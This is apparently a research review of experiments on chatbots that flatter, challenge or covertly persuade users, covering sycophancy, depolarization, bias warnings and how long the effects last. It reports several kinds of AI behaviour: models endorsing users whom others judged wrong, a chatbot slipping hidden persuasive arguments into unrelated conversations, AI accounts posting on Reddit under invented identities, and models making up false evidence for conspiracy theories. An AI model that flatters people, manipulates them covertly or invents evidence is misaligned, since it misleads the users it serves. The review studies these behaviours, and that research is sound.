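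Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that these chatbots worked mainly by providing information. A language model rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for how much the chatbot's statements contradicted stereotypes of the other party. The "opponent" chatbots averaged 2.83 and the pet chatbots 1.33. They differed less in friendliness and empathy, and in the ten-minute experiment the pet chatbot was more empathetic. In meta-analyses of contact between people, by contrast, lower anxiety and greater empathy explain more of the benefit than knowledge does.

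A chatbot that talks about cats has no opportunity to contradict a political stereotype, so the comparison was almost certain to show a large difference in content. Still, the ratings make it unlikely that friendliness alone produced the effect. To establish that information produced it, a study would need to compare two equally friendly "opponents", one confirming the stereotype and one contradicting it.

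Most of the warmth faded within a week of the five-minute chats. The difference fell from 9.75 points to 1.03, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined two follow-ups, they still found a small effect (d = 0.12), concentrated among the more extreme partisans.

### More moderate, but not much friendlier

If hostility came mainly from disagreement, bringing people's opinions closer together should also improve their feelings toward one another. Walter tested a chatbot designed to bring opinions closer. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their support for aid to Ukraine from 1 to 7 and talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version argued for the middle option, keeping aid at its current level, and used different arguments depending on which side the person was on. People who had already chosen the middle did not take part.

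The chatbot moved opinions 0.39 points closer to the middle than the comparison chatbot did. It also raised people's ratings of how well they could understand someone with an entirely different opinion. It had no detectable effect on feeling thermometer ratings or on whether people thought those with such opinions shared their moral values.

Walter calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but it was prompted to make people "feel validated" and leave with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The differences between the groups could therefore be partly due to validation. This matters especially for understanding, because reassuring people that they are right may make it harder for them to understand their opponents.

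A second experiment, in August 2025, compared the depolarizing chatbot with human persuaders and a written list of the same arguments, this time on immigration. The chatbot raised the belief that opponents share one's moral values by 2.9 points out of 100 but did not improve understanding, the reverse of the first experiment. The rise in warmth was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Understanding fell among people who talked to a human persuader and among those who read the list.

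Participants could then give part of a dollar to someone who had started on the other side of the issue. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average in every treatment, so the donations don't show that people treated their opponents better. The other two measures each improved in only one of the experiments, so neither improvement is well established.

The human persuaders received a dollar if they changed their partner's opinion. Their own opinions became slightly more moderate, but they reported understanding the other side less and felt slightly colder toward it. But people who defended their view against Zhu and colleagues' chatbot reported more state empathy than essay writers did. The results may differ because arguing with a person for money is more frustrating than arguing with a chatbot, though the studies also used different topics, scales and comparison groups.

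### When a chatbot takes the user's side

An opponent can also be a friend, a flatmate or a partner. When people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, it can endorse or question what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged every poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the posters' behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

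They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. People whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who met disapproval. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their own behaviour.

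The other two experiments used invented conflicts based on the Reddit posts, and the drop in willingness to repair the conflict was larger (1.45 and 1.03 points). Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

These results don't show how much good the disapproving chatbot did. The experiments had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so endorsement might have made people less willing to apologize, disapproval might have made them more willing, or both. Apologizing is also not always right. The forum had condemned the behaviour in the invented conflicts, but in the real ones nobody heard the other person's account.

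The content of the reply affected people's willingness to make amends. A warm, humanlike style had no detectable effect, and neither did telling people that a human had written the advice. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may have kept users focused on their own grievance. This finding was exploratory. A direct test would have a chatbot describe the other person's likely point of view without judging who was right.

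## How people respond to a chatbot that contradicts them

Researchers usually pay participants to finish a conversation with a chatbot. Someone using a chatbot at home can close it, switch to a more agreeable one, or decide it is biased and discount what it writes. A chatbot that softens opinions in an experiment could therefore have very little effect outside it.

### What people want from an adviser

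*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five preregistered studies of 3,075 American adults, run between January and April 2026. The conversations were about personal dilemmas, not politics, and all the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with people and supported their views, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because language models tend to affirm users even when not instructed to, the researchers had the model revise each neutral reply to remove any validating phrases.

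The last two studies added a challenging version of the chatbot, which questioned people's views and offered counterarguments. The researchers created it by inserting a hidden exchange in which the user seemed to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the challenging one differed in position and aim.

In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They cared more about emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) when it came from a person. The source made no clear difference for practical advice or new perspectives. These answers suggest that people would welcome a chatbot that challenges them, since it offers new perspectives.

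Yet the sycophantic chatbot gave people the kinds of support they had associated with friends and family. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not on information.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them than those who talked to the neutral one (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26). The researchers did not follow up on whether the later conversations went any worse.

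### Three weeks with a challenging chatbot

In the fourth study, 1,364 people had one of the three chatbots or none. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because a chatbot's agreement could do harm.

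Users of the challenging chatbot felt less understood than users of the sycophantic one, found the conversations less helpful, felt worse afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their own perspective, which a designer of such a chatbot might want. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic and neutral chatbots came to feel slightly more understood, but Ibrahim and colleagues report no such increase for the challenging one.

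Still, 84.3% of the participants with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between conditions. But they received a $10 bonus for completing the sessions, so the study cannot show how many would have returned to a challenging chatbot without pay.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), although they spent no less time with other people. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating the chatbot as an equal alternative to friends and family for personal advice.

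A mediation analysis linked the drop in satisfaction to how much better understood users felt by people than by the chatbot. This gap was 0.56 points among users of the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic one.

Ibrahim and colleagues mostly compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. This comparison isolates the effect of affirmation but does not show whether being challenged for three weeks benefited people. Intellectual humility was the same after sycophantic and neutral conversations (d = 0.01), and emotional well-being did not differ between the sycophantic chatbot and either of the others.

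### Which chatbot people chose

In the fifth study, 500 participants each described a personal situation and exchanged three turns with each of three chatbots, which were labelled A, B and C and presented in random order. They then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. A test of whether the three were equally popular gave a chi-square of 103.35, which implies that either 20.4% or 25.0% of participants picked the challenging chatbot.

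People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to explain their choice by saying that the chatbot was the easiest to talk to and, especially, that it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they cited useful advice as a reason, so those who chose the sycophantic chatbot did not do so because they thought it gave better advice.

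Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to counter sycophancy. A challenging chatbot could still attract users, since a substantial minority preferred it even for personal problems. But they may mostly be people who already welcome criticism, in which case the option would not reach the people who most need it. Three turns of conversation also give only a first impression, and someone who had followed bad advice from an agreeable chatbot might choose differently the next time.

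### One agreeable conversation about a quarrel

In an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a sycophantic chatbot might make people less satisfied with their relationships by turning them against whoever they had quarrelled with. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and their perspective-taking was no lower.

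This seems to conflict with Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which reports that agreeable chatbots made users less empathetic in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But those experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval. If endorsement has about the same effect as a neutral reply, much of the difference in empathy may have come from the disapproval.

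That would be evidence for challenging people, and it would mean that removing the flattery is not enough. This reading is tentative because the experiments measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked about willingness to repair the relationship, and that willingness could fall even if a person still fully understood the other side.

### More accurate, less respected

Disagreement also lowers a chatbot's ratings when the conversation is about policy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

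The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, point out faulty reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. It was also told to stay respectful and not to disagree needlessly. The baseline version had no instructions about its manner, and the other two were mildly or strongly sycophantic.

The first row of the table comes from a separate automated test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The other rows come from the discussions with participants.

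| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that changed the user's opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that moved the rating away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

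The objective chatbot was by far the hardest to push into error, but people rated it lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Its scores for satisfaction (3.76) and trust (3.73) were also well below the baseline's (4.41 and 4.26). All three scores were still above the midpoint, so people liked the objective chatbot less but did not dislike it.

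The baseline scored about as well as the two sycophantic versions. It already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in automated tests. A company that made its chatbot more objective would therefore lose approval that its ordinary model already gets.

Opinions changed about equally often with all four versions, but compared with the baseline, the objective chatbot moved people 0.36 points toward disagreeing with the proposals. The evidence for the effect on confidence is weaker. Each version had about 50 people with three discussions each, so the percentages correspond to roughly 20 discussions that lowered confidence with the objective chatbot and five with the baseline. The overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

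Naveed and Fain note that their prompts did not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. If the phrasing caused the dislike, part of the gap is avoidable. Isley and colleagues showed that a model can rewrite critical comments to be more receptive while nearly always keeping their verdict.

In a second study, on criticism of people's own work, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the chatbots and revised their drafts. People who used the objective chatbot added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were not detectably better. The emails were simple complaints about a wrong delivery and a noisy neighbour, which left limited room for good criticism to improve them.

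### Nuance can be popular

People reward more than agreement. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 conversations between people from 74 countries and 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, participants saw two to four replies from different models and rated each from "terrible" to "perfect". Software then estimated the probability that a reply showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, toxicity or nuance, defined as including several points of view to give a full picture.

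Reasoning and nuance, which the researchers combined because they usually occurred together, predicted high ratings better than any other quality. The report puts the gain at 18% higher odds of being the favourite reply for every 10-point rise in the estimated probability. That figure takes a tenth of the effect of a 100-point rise. Compounding the same coefficient properly gives about 11%:

e^(0.1 × 1.036) − 1 ≈ 0.11

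The association was stronger in conversations about topics the participants considered controversial. Personal stories made a reply less popular, while compassionate replies were rated slightly higher.

This suggests that people might accept counterarguments as part of a fuller answer, but it isn't evidence that they enjoy opposition, because a nuanced reply need not contradict anyone. However, the neutral chatbot in the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues also gave several perspectives, and people chose it clearly less often than the sycophantic one. People who want help with a personal problem may care more about being understood than people asking about a public controversy do. The two studies also asked for different judgments, since Kyrychenko and colleagues collected ratings of single replies rather than whole conversations.

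Users who thought an AI should reflect their own values or culture gave less weight to reasoning and nuance, and more to curiosity, than those who didn't. Users rated toxic replies lower on average, but those who wrote toxic messages themselves were more tolerant of such replies. If developers trained a model to suit each user's ratings, it could become least likely to offer other points of view to the users who least want to hear them.

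### How a warning of bias weakens persuasion

A user who distrusts a chatbot may keep talking to it but give its arguments less weight. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1 and instructed to remain truthful, tried over three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view.

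Before the chat, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four screens. The first was blank. The second warned in general terms that AI systems can be biased and should be treated as helpful tools instead of final authorities. The third claimed to Democrats that ChatGPT's training data skewed right, and to Republicans that it skewed left. The fourth added facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the opposing party, with a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

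| Screen before the chat | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | – |
| Partisan bias | 0.93 | 23% |
| Partisan bias, with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning made no detectable difference, but the strongest warning cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Everyone talked to the same model with the same prompt, so the drop came from what people believed about the chatbot. The warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, and they did not appear to work only on strong partisans or on people who already distrusted AI.

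The warning may actually have reduced the chatbot's effect by somewhat more than 28%. Every group heard the argument, so the experiment couldn't measure how far agreement would have fallen without it, and regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the change. If agreement would have fallen by 0.2 points anyway, the chatbot itself lowered it by 1.00 points without the warning and 0.66 with it, a reduction of 34%.

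DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote and argued more, but were not clearly more dismissive. On average, they still moved considerably toward the economists' view, so the warning did not produce the general boomerang effect that reactance theory describes. They were less willing to use an AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20), which matters for a product that depends on repeat use.

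Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased, even without being warned about bias. If disagreement makes people suspicious, and suspicion makes them harder to persuade, a challenging chatbot would gradually lose influence over the people it contradicts most often. The warning experiment lasted only three rounds and cannot show whether this happens.

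### When people keep their view

Studies can report very different rates of people keeping their view when an AI disagrees, because the studies use different tasks. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, people made a diagnosis and then heard the AI's recommendation. When the AI agreed, their confidence rose by 0.96 points. When it disagreed, their confidence fell by only 0.09 points on average. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports existing beliefs.

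The small average might suggest that people ignored the AI's disagreement, but they switched to its diagnosis in 148 of the 324 cases, or 46%. Those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, and those who kept their own diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence. The two changes nearly cancel out:

(148 × 0.24 − 176 × 0.36) / 324 ≈ −0.09

The average therefore combines confidence in two different diagnoses. This makes it poor evidence of confirmation bias, because the people most affected by the disagreement had changed their diagnosis and were rating the new one.

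Someone choosing between diagnoses can also change her answer after a small shift in belief, from 55% sure of one to 55% sure of the other. The same shift would barely show on an opinion scale. People may also have less at stake in a diagnosis than in a political opinion, and more reason to trust the AI's answer over their own. The economic beliefs fall somewhere between the two, because they are political but experts can correct them. About a third of the people who received no warning reversed their view on these. By contrast, opinions barely moved in the debates Jiang and colleagues studied.

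Whether the task invites argument also matters. A debate does, whereas a diagnosis task in which the AI simply makes a recommendation gives people little occasion to argue. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI. The AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that it could be persuaded, and when they had the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when they received a one-way message, since they could not argue with either kind of partner.

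A chatbot that challenges people's opinions might make them feel more respected by showing that it is willing to change its mind, but this would also encourage them to argue, which makes them harder to persuade. The arguing may still be useful if the aim is to get people to examine their opinions rather than change them, but these experiments measured only whether people changed their minds.

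## How long the effects last and whether they occur in ordinary use

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of the conversation. Some may disappear within weeks, and people may never have such conversations outside a study.

### What remains after weeks or months

Researchers can ask the same people the same questions later and divide the remaining effect by the initial one. The table gives this share for several experiments.

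| What the conversation changed | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | 11% |
| General intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Opinions on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Opinions on British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Belief in conspiracy theories not discussed in the chat | 2 months | About 87% (before the data were corrected) |
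| Opinions on social media | 9 weeks | 16% (could be none) |
| Opinions on British policy proposals | 5–10 months | 14% |

Effects on political opinions fade considerably. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This doesn't show that an AI's influence lasts longer, because the humans had moved opinions less to begin with. If the same share of the debaters' effect had remained, about a seventh, it would have been little more than 1 point. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

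The loss seems to slow down. If 60% of the remaining change in opinion faded every month, only about 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part stays.

Some other effects lasted better. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, a writer for the research organization Forethought, notes that the reduction in conspiracy belief in the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand lasted at least two months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* reports the same gain in humility after two weeks as immediately after the conversation, though the confidence interval allows for a loss of up to about half the gain. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes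 in human moral values*, 47 of the 53 participants returned after about two weeks, and the change in their judgments was still present, but the group was too small to show how much of it had faded.

Effects on policy opinions may fade faster than effects on factual beliefs, because an opinion can depend on which considerations come to mind that week, while someone who has learned that a piece of evidence is false has less reason to believe it again. A pilot that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran before their field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, offers some support. In July 2026, they paid American voters to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved an index of five opinions by 0.17 standard deviations,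 which fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine. The effect on one factual belief, that scientists consider social media harmful, faded more slowly, from 0.19 to about 0.10 after eight weeks.

The share of the effect that remains also depends on what happens in the comparison group. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), Corbett and Tangen had some people discuss their most strongly held misconception with a chatbot, while others read a textbook refutation or had a neutral chat. Ten days later, belief in the misconception was lowest in the group that had discussed it and highest in the neutral chat group. At two months, the chatbot's advantage over the textbook had narrowed.

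The benefit of discussing a misconception, compared with having a neutral chat, also shrank, and a reanalysis in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) shows two causes. Belief in the misconception rebounded by 6.0 points among people who had discussed it and fell by 9.8 points among people who had only had the neutral chat. The fall in the neutral-chat group accounts for about 62% of the narrowing, or 39% if the people who dropped out of that group held much stronger misconceptions than the analysis assumed. Some people in that group may have looked up their misconception after being asked about it repeatedly. Judging by the narrowing alone would overestimate how far the people who discussed their misconception had relapsed.

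Even a brief change can matter if people act on it at once, as they did when they signed petitions in the experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues.

### Judging the news without the chatbot

A chatbot can correct a false belief without teaching its user to recognize new false claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested for this over four weeks. In each of three sessions, 67 people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which argued against wrong answers and confirmed right ones. Finally, they judged new items alone.

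People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than before talking to it. When their first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. The researchers had already removed six items that the chatbot misjudged, so its advice was more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

The improvement did not carry over to new items. In the last session, people's unaided accuracy after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy before using the chatbot in each session also fell, by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but this could be due to chance.

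Rani and colleagues warn that the chatbot may have weakened people's own ability to detect misinformation. But every participant used it, so the decline could also reflect boredom with a repetitive task. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the sharper drop at the end of sessions could come from short-term dependence on the chatbot or from tiredness. The study does show that three sessions of successful correction brought no visible gain in skill. A comparison group that judged the same items without a chatbot would show whether the chatbot did harm.

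The researchers also looked for conversational strategies that might teach people more. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before the conversation (r = 0.46), while people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (r = −0.31). People may learn from guiding questions but not from ready answers. Alternatively, because the chatbot reacted to what people had already answered, it may have asked more questions of those who were right.

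### Preparing for a discussion with a person

People may also use a chatbot to rehearse for an argument with someone else. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues had 83 students discuss with a GPT-3.5 chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. For five to ten rounds, the chatbot opposed the student's arguments, reinforced them, or gave one argument on each side. The student then discussed the same question by text for about ten minutes with "a real person", a confederate who used scripted arguments, disagreed at first and gradually moved toward consensus.

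| | Opposing chatbot | Balanced chatbot | Reinforcing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who changed their stance | 59% | 31% | 33% |
| Later exchanges in which the student agreed with the person | 31% | 39% | 49% |
| Later exchanges in which the student disagreed | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | 4.56 | 5.49 | 5.17 |

The article's introduction says that students changed their stance during the discussion with the person, but the researchers measured the changes by comparing what students told the chatbot before and after talking to it. They also counted a change from "agree" to "not sure" as a shift. The opposing chatbot differed significantly from the balanced one (p < 0.05) but not from the reinforcing one, though the gaps were similar (28 and 26 percentage points). With fewer than 30 students per group, the evidence is borderline in both cases.

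In the later discussion with a person, students who had faced an opposing chatbot agreed less often than those who had talked to a reinforcing one, but they hardly disagreed more. Instead, they gave more mixed or unclear responses, such as "Yes and no". A chatbot that contradicts people evidently doesn't have to make them argumentative with the next person they talk to. In their comments, students from the opposing group tended to praise the person's reasoning, while the others more often mentioned friendliness.

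The statistical test treated 502 exchanges as independent even though each student contributed about six, which makes the differences in agreement look more certain than they are. The confederate also kept talking until the two agreed, so the experiment can't show whether preparation helps people reach agreement. The human discussion followed immediately and was on the same topic. In Hruschka and Appel's experiment, participants' more receptive wording had disappeared by the time they replied to someone on a different topic.

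### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

In all these studies, the researchers chose what people talked about. After their social-media pilot, Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot for whatever they liked and had it argue only when a particular topic came up.

The researchers recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to a platform that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice conversations and other common features. Participants used it for four weeks, long enough to become familiar with it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

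| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued covertly against the user's view | Neutral, about autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Neutral, about autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the user's view |

The issue was universal basic income, a regular payment that everyone would receive without conditions. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it can be raised naturally in conversations about jobs, taxes or automation. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to explain the idea and then argue for or against it in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation and only where this fitted. Someone asking how automation might affect her work could get an ordinary answer with a short argument for basic income added. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten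 conversations.

After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 after the single overt conversation. On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect of the stealth chatbot and no sign of an effect building up.

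Even though the stealth version was restrained, people in that group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the platform was biased (0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (0.13), and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11). However, they did not send significantly fewer messages during the experiment.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The effect could have been this small because the model or the prompt was weak. The two models on the platform were persuasive enough. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The social-media pilot showed that hidden instructions could work too, at least when people were paid to discuss the topic. But those instructions had the chatbot argue its case throughout the discussion,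 so the pilot does not show that one or two sentences would be enough.

The chatbot also had few chances to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups. By the end, 40% of the stealth group had still never seen a mention. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to bring up other issues, because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

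Rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who heard such an argument, its average effect on them was about:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so rarity cut the effect roughly in half and something else reduced it by another factor of five. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion heard an average of 1.87 persuasive arguments, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they did not seem to be any more persuaded.

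The argument about basic income may have been too diluted by other talk to persuade users. Stealth conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chats. A user who wants help with a budget also has little reason to think about a passing remark on national policy. This explanation fits the evidence that chatbots persuade through sustained, informative argument.

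Fading probably also contributed to the gap between the two effects. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the chat, whereas some people in the stealth group had last read about basic income weeks before the survey. Among participants who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the stealth effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This is only suggestive, because these participants were not a random group. If the overt effect faded as in the British study, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month (0.36 × 0.4), which is about four times the stealth effect rather than ten. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

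Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be, including the payments, the added openings and an issue on which few people had firm views. Other features made it harder, since the instruction was deliberately mild, the researchers did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material. The results are also weak evidence about a chatbot that openly opposes its user, because someone who agrees to an argument gives it far more attention. The main uncertainty about such a chatbot is how many people would choose it and keep using it without pay, which the three-week advice study by Ibrahim and colleagues did not resolve.

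### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no sign that campaigns or governments have influenced large numbers of people with chatbots, which they should be able to do if chatbots can out-argue champion debaters. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, but they lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five that had used its models, none of which had gained a real audience.

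Tadepalli's most relevant example is a campaign that used chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand people targeted. In an experiment, by contrast, everyone has agreed in advance to pay attention, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion".

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes the same obstacle in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He thinks persuading someone in a conversation is the easy part, getting their attention is difficult, and changing a settled view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Chatbot replies cost very little, so most of that money presumably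 goes on reaching people.

The low response rate is direct evidence for this obstacle. The election results are much weaker evidence because they don't compare voters who encountered AI persuasion with similar voters who did not, and the Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. The advertisements also weren't conversations. A polling error of four points has many possible causes and could easily hide an effect of one point. Velez and colleagues needed a randomized experiment with thousands of people to detect their stealth effect, and the estimate for the single question about $1,500 payments still ranged from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Without such an experiment, a modest effect would go unnoticed, so the lack of visible effects is mainly evidence against very large ones.

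Linch shares Tadepalli's doubts and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments, but stresses that it is hard to know. He also describes a case where AI seems to have persuaded people outside a paid study. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. The AI accounts, which used invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing views. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

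Few conversations with ordinary chatbots are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even small percentages amount to many conversations. Researchers will not know how much these conversations change opinions until they measure both how often people encounter persuasive replies and what effect those replies have.

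## Accuracy, disclosure and consent as design choices

A conversation with a chatbot might rid the user who wants to ban cars of a mistaken belief, or give her a new one. Both could feel much the same to her, because a language model can write a false claim as fluently as a true one. The outcome depends largely on choices other people made beforehand about which side to assign the chatbot in the system prompt, whether to let it invent evidence, and how much to tell the user about its aim.

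### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Recruiting undecided people made the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

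An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. In every experiment except the one with the accuracy instruction, the prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for either side.

| Chatbot | Rise in belief after arguments for the theory | Fall after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
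| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o moved people about as far toward believing a theory as away from it. Its safeguards made no clear difference, because the standard version argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

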